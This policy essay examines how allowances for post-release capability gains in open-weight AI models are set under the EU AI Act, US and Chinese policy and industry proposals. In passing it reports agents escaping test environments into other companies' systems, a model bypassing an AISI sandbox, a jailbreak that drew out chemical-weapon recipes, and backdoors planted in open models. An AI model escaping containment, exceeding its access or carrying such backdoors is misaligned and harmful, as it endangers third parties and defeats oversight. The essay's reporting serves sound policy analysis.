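The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For an open model, an order to restrict access could stop only the provider's own distribution in the EU.

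The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

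Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but says the 30 or so replies were about safety. If Mondaq is right about how the questions were divided, a Chinese developer of open models may have received only the ones about training data. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it has asked any of them how they allow for later capability gains.

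Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had replied by November and that the Commission was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

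Those incidents happened on systems the companies controlled. Open-weight developers have far less information when people misuse copies on their own machines, so monitoring seems unlikely to provide much early warning.

The enforcement steps made public by early December were all requests for information, and none specifically targeted an open-weight release. Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible.

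### A margin with no stated size

The word "appropriate" leaves open the most important number, the size of the margin. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, without giving a size, unit or period. The imagined model reached 42 tasks in testing, and the next tier is at 60. A company with a margin of 5 would publish it, a company with a margin of 20 would hold it back, and both could say they had followed Measure 4.1.

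Elsewhere, the drafters specify the resources of outside attackers who might steal a model's weights as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. They could have set similar figures for people who might modify a published model, which would have required every signatory to test and set margins against modifiers with at least those resources.

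In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for very specific commitments, so the Code should refer to sources that can change with it, such as incident databases and current risk-management standards. They also want providers to be free to find less burdensome methods that are equally safe. For these reasons, the draft contained no key performance indicators and relied on stronger reporting instead. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, still called parts of the draft overly complex and inflexible.

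There is a good technical argument for leaving a single figure out of the Code. The same margin gives much more protection on some tests than on others, so any single figure would have been too large for some risks and too small for others.

This doesn't explain why signatories can leave the unit and the period unstated. Oliver and colleagues themselves wrote that providers should clearly understand how to meet each measure. The AI Office could ask every signatory to state the unit of its margin, how long the margin should last and how much money it assumes a modifier will spend, while letting the company choose the amounts. The Code wouldn't need to change, because Measure 7.2 already requires details of the margin.

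The AI Office is also the only body that can compare the answers, because it receives the reports with almost no redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, so the summary may not include the size of a margin.

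## Who decides how much enhancement to assume

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep a safety margin, but each chooses its size. The developer usually decides alone, although outside reviewers, government institutes, regulators and the companies that deploy open models also have relevant information. A public dispute over whether developers should keep deciding alone began in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the strongest American models and US officials considered restricting open weights.

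### What each party can see

Before a release, the developer knows the most about the model. Its staff know what went into the training data and which tests they ran or skipped, and they can fine-tune another copy if a result worries them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate sections on internal responsibility for managing risk and on input from outside experts. DeepSeek requires its ethics committee to approve its more capable open releases. But the people who make these decisions work for a company that wants to publish, and DeepSeek does not make public its record of the margin it allows for later gains.

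After releasing a model's weights, a developer can see very little of how people use it. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude, its closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. It also reports that Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions, after which the model gave recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. Mindgard told Moonshot, which had not replied when CBS News published the story, but a malicious user would not have reported the problem at all.

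Reviewers invited by a developer see only part of its information, under conditions the developer sets. METR, for example, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement and never learned the criteria for judging the results. A reviewer in that position can improve a test but can't tell the public whether the allowance for later gains is large enough.

Government institutes can test an open model without the developer's permission, but often only once anyone can download it. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Standard in September 2026, says that Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to contain a model during a test. Moonshot had released K3 in July, so the finding could help defenders prepare but could not affect the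 release.

| Party | What it knows | What it can't see | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's committee | Training data, unpublished tests, its own forecast of later gains | What people do with private copies | Makes the decision |
| Invited reviewers | The methods and results that the developer shares | Anything the developer withholds, sometimes including its criteria | Advice |
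| Government institute testing published weights | What the model can do after the enhancements the institute tries | Removed training data, the developer's forecast | None |
| EU AI Office | Reports from many companies, including their margins | Private copies, and sometimes the full report until after release | Can restrict later distribution in the EU |
| Company deploying a modified copy | Its own changes, users and incidents | Every other copy | None |

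Institutes and deployers learn how much people can enhance a model only after the developer has decided to release it. Their findings could still correct the developer's allowance for its next model if the developer receives and acts on them.

### Government positions outside the EU

The US position changed quickly in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

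By early August the administration had moved the other way. UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the White House told the main AI companies on 4 August that its draft safety framework would exempt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, from government safety tests. The administration had said in June that its tests were voluntary and meant for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that officials had explained the framework to a few companies instead of the public, and that the exemption widened a serious gap in federal oversight.

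Under that plan, government testers would examine closed models, whose developers can still correct a mistake, but skip open-weight models, whose developers can't. The best defence of the plan is that Washington can't stop a Chinese company from releasing its weights, so a test that binds only American developers might send users to Chinese models. This is a good argument against giving the government a veto, but a weaker one against testing. Officials could still download a published model, see how much more capable they can make it on a modest budget, and warn the people who would have to defend against it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already compared DeepSeek's models with American ones.

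According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the United States has no uniform federal rules on AI and relies on state laws, such as California's, and companies' own safety policies. The commentary describes a different approach in South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to ten fields of use, including energy, healthcare, hiring and lending. Such a rule doesn't need a forecast of later gains, because a hospital has the same duties however capable its model becomes. But it doesn't cover someone who modifies a model at home to plan an attack, because that person isn't offering a service in any of the ten fields.

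China has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework each year since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Research institutes and companies helped write it. According to OhmyNews, the framework has five risk grades, to which each industry adds detailed rules. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new uses of AI and avoid liability if they meet certain conditions.

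Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the 2025 edition as non-binding but as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations, and noted its growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. OhmyNews describes the same route for version 3.0, in which the framework feeds into national standards, then industry rules, then each company's own grading of its systems. For open weights, it matters a lot whether companies will have to grade the model they tested or the model that a skilled modifier could make from it. A model with a low grade at release might belong two grades higher after others have modified it for a year.

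China has shown it can hold AI products back. The Standard reports that Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But those rules covered services to the public, and a company that posts weights on an international site isn't necessarily offering such a service. The government also has reasons to favour open models. The Wire China reports that President Xi Jinping, speaking the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", although he also warned about AI in the same speech.

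The British government has mainly contributed research and testing. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open-weight systems with increasing transparency, allowing widespread testing by outsiders and reducing market concentration, but says they also pose unique risks. The institute is not a regulator, so its findings about later gains affect a release only if the developer chooses to act on them.

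### The letter against restrictions

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a group of technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed a letter asking US policymakers not to prohibit open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which hosts the letter, listed more than 270 by 3 August.

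The signatories argue that open weights let companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They say this creates competition, which keeps prices down, and lets customers avoid depending on a single provider. They also say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe, because a company can suffer a breach or a failure that outsiders never detect.

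The Standard reports that Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. This supports the point about defenders.

The signatories acknowledge that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". An enhancement allowance covers harm that nobody has demonstrated yet. A release rule that followed their principle strictly would therefore set the allowance at zero, and the weights would already be public by the time the first harm was demonstrated.

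The signatories could reply that a forecast of later gains is a guess, while the benefits of open models are visible now. A possible compromise is to act on capabilities that testing has demonstrated. If a developer's own testers can fine-tune a copy of the model until it gives a novice real help with a pathogen, the developer has evidence to act on before anyone is harmed.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and smaller companies build products on models they can't afford to train. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A financial interest doesn't make the signatories' argument wrong, but these companies would bear only a small part of the harm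 if an open release went badly.

The letter's claim that openness helps defenders depends on someone doing the defensive work. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, distinguishes between opposing limits on open models as a category and committing code, models and research to a shared defence. On 27 July Nvidia brought together Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance to make that second kind of commitment. Google and OpenAI did not join. Supporting the letter requires almost nothing of a company, while joining the alliance at least commits it to some of the work that would fall to defenders if the allowance for later capability gains were too small.

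The signatories also defend distillation as a widely used and legitimate way to improve models and ask for narrow legal remedies where companies use it unlawfully. Distillation affects the size of the allowance because an old open model can improve by training on a stronger model's answers. If governments restricted distillation from closed models, developers could assume somewhat smaller gains, but old models could still be trained on the answers of other open models.

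### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in a post the company published on 27 July. He said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

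He proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with the signatories on competition and customer control but disputed their claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

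His main example is biology. He worries that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. In the release inequality, the threshold *T* for biological risk would barely rise while *A(t)* kept growing. The signatories have a stronger case on software, where defences improve faster. Both sides could therefore be right about different dangers, and a release policy that treats all dangers alike would be wrong about at least one of them.

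Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and cheap open competitors limit what it can charge. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and said this had never been his goal. Mandatory testing would also favour companies that already test heavily, because they would have less new work than rivals that publish weights with little testing.

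David Sacks, a technology investor, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. The objection is that a testing office would be slow and would hold back good models along with bad ones. Kahn (2026) replied in *Fortune* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A driver will be much the same a week after the test, and officials can withdraw the licence later, but a tester who passes an open-weight model has to account for versions that don't exist yet and can't take the pass back.

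This is a more serious problem for Amodei's proposal than the cost. He wrote that testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, instead of the question being settled in advance. But tests can't measure how much future methods will improve a model, so someone would still have to choose an allowance for those gains. The exemption for less capable models needs an allowance too. If the cut-off is 50 points and people can add 15 points after release, a model that scores 45 is exempt from testing but could later reach 60.

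Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. But eight days after his post, the White House told companies that open models would be exempt.

### The case against leaving it to developers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the policy research organisation Centre for Future Generations, made a related argument a year earlier in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They object that developers decide alone whether to release weights, with no shared standard. They accept that OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss may seem sensible, but call it a moving target because it depended on the company's internal framework and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable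 tests. Those companies may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders could only take their word for it.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions. For the most dangerous fields, they suggest that only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* likewise bases the degree of openness on demonstrated safety. Özcan and colleagues also want stronger safeguards and better defences, including stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as an existing body that regularly reviews how new technology affects a treaty.

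The organisation has no model to sell, although researchers who design AI institutions may be more inclined than others to think that new ones are needed. The best reply to them is that a shared standard has to include a figure for later enhancement, and nobody has measured how fast fixed weights improve. Agreeing on a figure could take years, and an official one might look more certain than the evidence justifies. Restricted access is also vulnerable to leaks, because a verified user who leaks one copy makes the release open.

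These objections are stronger against requiring every developer to use the same margin than against requiring every developer to disclose the basis for its own. If each developer had to state the danger, budget and date behind its margin, DeepSeek and Alibaba could still have published a weaker test than OpenAI's, but readers would have known it was weaker.

### Leaving it to the companies that deploy open models

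Microsoft and Nvidia's joint guidance, published in October 2026, covers what happens after an organisation downloads a model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports its main argument, that risk depends on how an organisation uses a model and which safeguards it adds, as well as on the model's openness. An organisation that runs an open model may therefore have to supply its own filters and monitoring.

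Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to check where a model came from before studying how it behaves. If the original developer signs the file cryptographically, a downloader can confirm that nobody has altered it. Testing can't replace this check. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When they ran the model through a coding tool, it leaked project credentials whenever a trigger appeared. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

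The companies recommend watching for new variants and new kinds of misuse after deployment, and keeping controls that staff can update quickly, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. This is a sensible way to deal with later enhancement within one organisation. For example, a bank that learns of a new technique for removing refusals can tighten its filters the same day.

The advice also suits the companies that wrote it. Both sell computing for running open models, and Microsoft also sells security products, so advising customers to add controls creates demand for what they sell. The advice also leaves customers responsible for problems that a model's developer might have prevented, and many customers may not be ready for that. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that organisations are adopting open models for their lower cost,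 privacy and control, and that many are not addressing the risks.

Even a perfectly careful deployer protects only its own systems, staff and customers. If a developer allows too little for later capability gains, deployers can make up for the mistake when the danger is an accident, a data leak or misuse by their own users. They can't stop someone who downloads the model to plan an attack, because that person won't install filters on their own copy.

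### Who pays for a wrong guess

Too small an allowance for later capability gains can harm people who had no part in the decision, while too large an allowance deprives people of a useful model. Those who set the allowance rarely bear the full consequences of both mistakes, and this affects their choice even if they agree about the science.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 10 units to everyone together. If later enhancement took the model past the capability threshold, it would do 100 units of harm. Let *p* be the chance of that happening. Publishing does more good than harm on average if *p* is below 10%. Now suppose that the person deciding receives only a share *b* of the benefit *B* and bears only a share *h* of the harm *H*. That person gains from publishing whenever

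$$p < \frac{b}{h} \times \frac{B}{H}$$

The last column converts this into an allowance, which is how far below the threshold a model must score before each decision-maker would publish it. The calculation assumes that later gains are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40 points.

| Who decides | Share of benefit | Share of harm | Publishes if *p* is below | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
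| Someone who counts every benefit and harm | 100% | 100% | 10% | 36 points |
| A developer | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16 points |
| An official whom the public blames for disasters | 10% | 50% | 2% | 39.2 points |

If the threshold is 60, a model that scores 35 has room for 25 points of later gains. The developer would publish it, although the expected harm outweighs the benefit. A model that scores 22 has room for 38 points. Publishing it would do more good than harm on average, but the official would block it. All three decision-makers used the same forecast, so better measurements of later gains would not settle their disagreement.

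Liability law could narrow the gap by making developers pay for more of the harm. If the developer's share of the harm rose from 5% to 30%, the same as its share of the benefit, its allowance would rise from 16 points to 36. This would be hard to achieve in practice, because a victim would have to trace the harm back through anonymous modified copies to the original weights, and a disaster could cost far more than the company owns. Exemptions from liability, like those in China's sandboxes, lower the developer's share of the harm, although the conditions attached to them may partly offset this.

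The main options for deciding the allowance spread these costs differently.

| Option | If the allowance is too small | If the allowance is too large | Who can notice the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | The public bears most of the harm, and the developer some loss of reputation | The developer loses business, and users lose a model | Mainly the developer |
| Published thresholds and margins | The same people, but the developer has to explain a failed forecast | The same people, but users can argue for release | Anyone able to test the weights |
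| Independent review | The public, with some of the blame falling on the reviewers | The developer pays for the review and the delay, and users wait | Reviewers, if they are free to publish |
| A regulator's fixed margin | The public, with the regulator answerable | Every developer the rule covers, and their users | Anyone, but changing the rule takes time |

Leaving the decision to the developer is quick and uses the best information. It has the weakness shown in the worked example, and competition makes that weakness worse, since a company that assumes larger gains than its rivals loses customers to them and may prevent no harm. A careful developer would still hold back some models that a careless one would publish, so the results depend heavily on who runs each company.

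Publishing the threshold and the margin takes little effort and lets outsiders check the forecast later. A company can still choose a small margin or drop its threshold, as xAI did with the limits in its draft framework. But it has to change a published number in public, and other developers can use the record of failed forecasts to set their own margins.

Independent reviewers don't profit from a release, but they need the developer's cooperation to see anything before publication, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Review also takes time, and the outside reviewers of gpt-oss could recommend only quick changes. If a law gave reviewers access and let them publish their conclusions, they would depend less on the developer's goodwill. They might then lean towards caution, as officials do, because reviewers get no credit when a model turns out to be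 harmless.

A fixed margin is the easiest rule to enforce but the hardest to get right, because some models can improve much more than others after release. Suppose a regulator requires every open model to score at least 20 points below a threshold of 60. The rule blocks a model that scores 50, even if it has already had so much training that people could raise its score only to 55. Another model scores 35 because its developer filtered biology out of the training data. The rule allows it, and people later restore 30 points, which brings it to 65. A larger margin would stop the second model but block many more like the first.

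A regulator could avoid some of these errors by specifying what each developer must disclose about its allowance and letting the developer choose the amount. Independent reviewers would then check whether the amount follows from the tests. If the amount is too low, they could show it, and so could anyone with the weights after release. Small developers with weak models could make a much shorter disclosure, as Amodei's exemption would allow.

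A national rule cannot set the allowance for developers in other countries. If American developers had to leave room for 36 points of later gains while Chinese developers left room for 16, the strongest open models would come from China, and American users and attackers could download them. An international agreement on biological risk alone would be easier to reach than a general one, because no government gains from a pandemic. It would also cover the danger against which defences improve most slowly.
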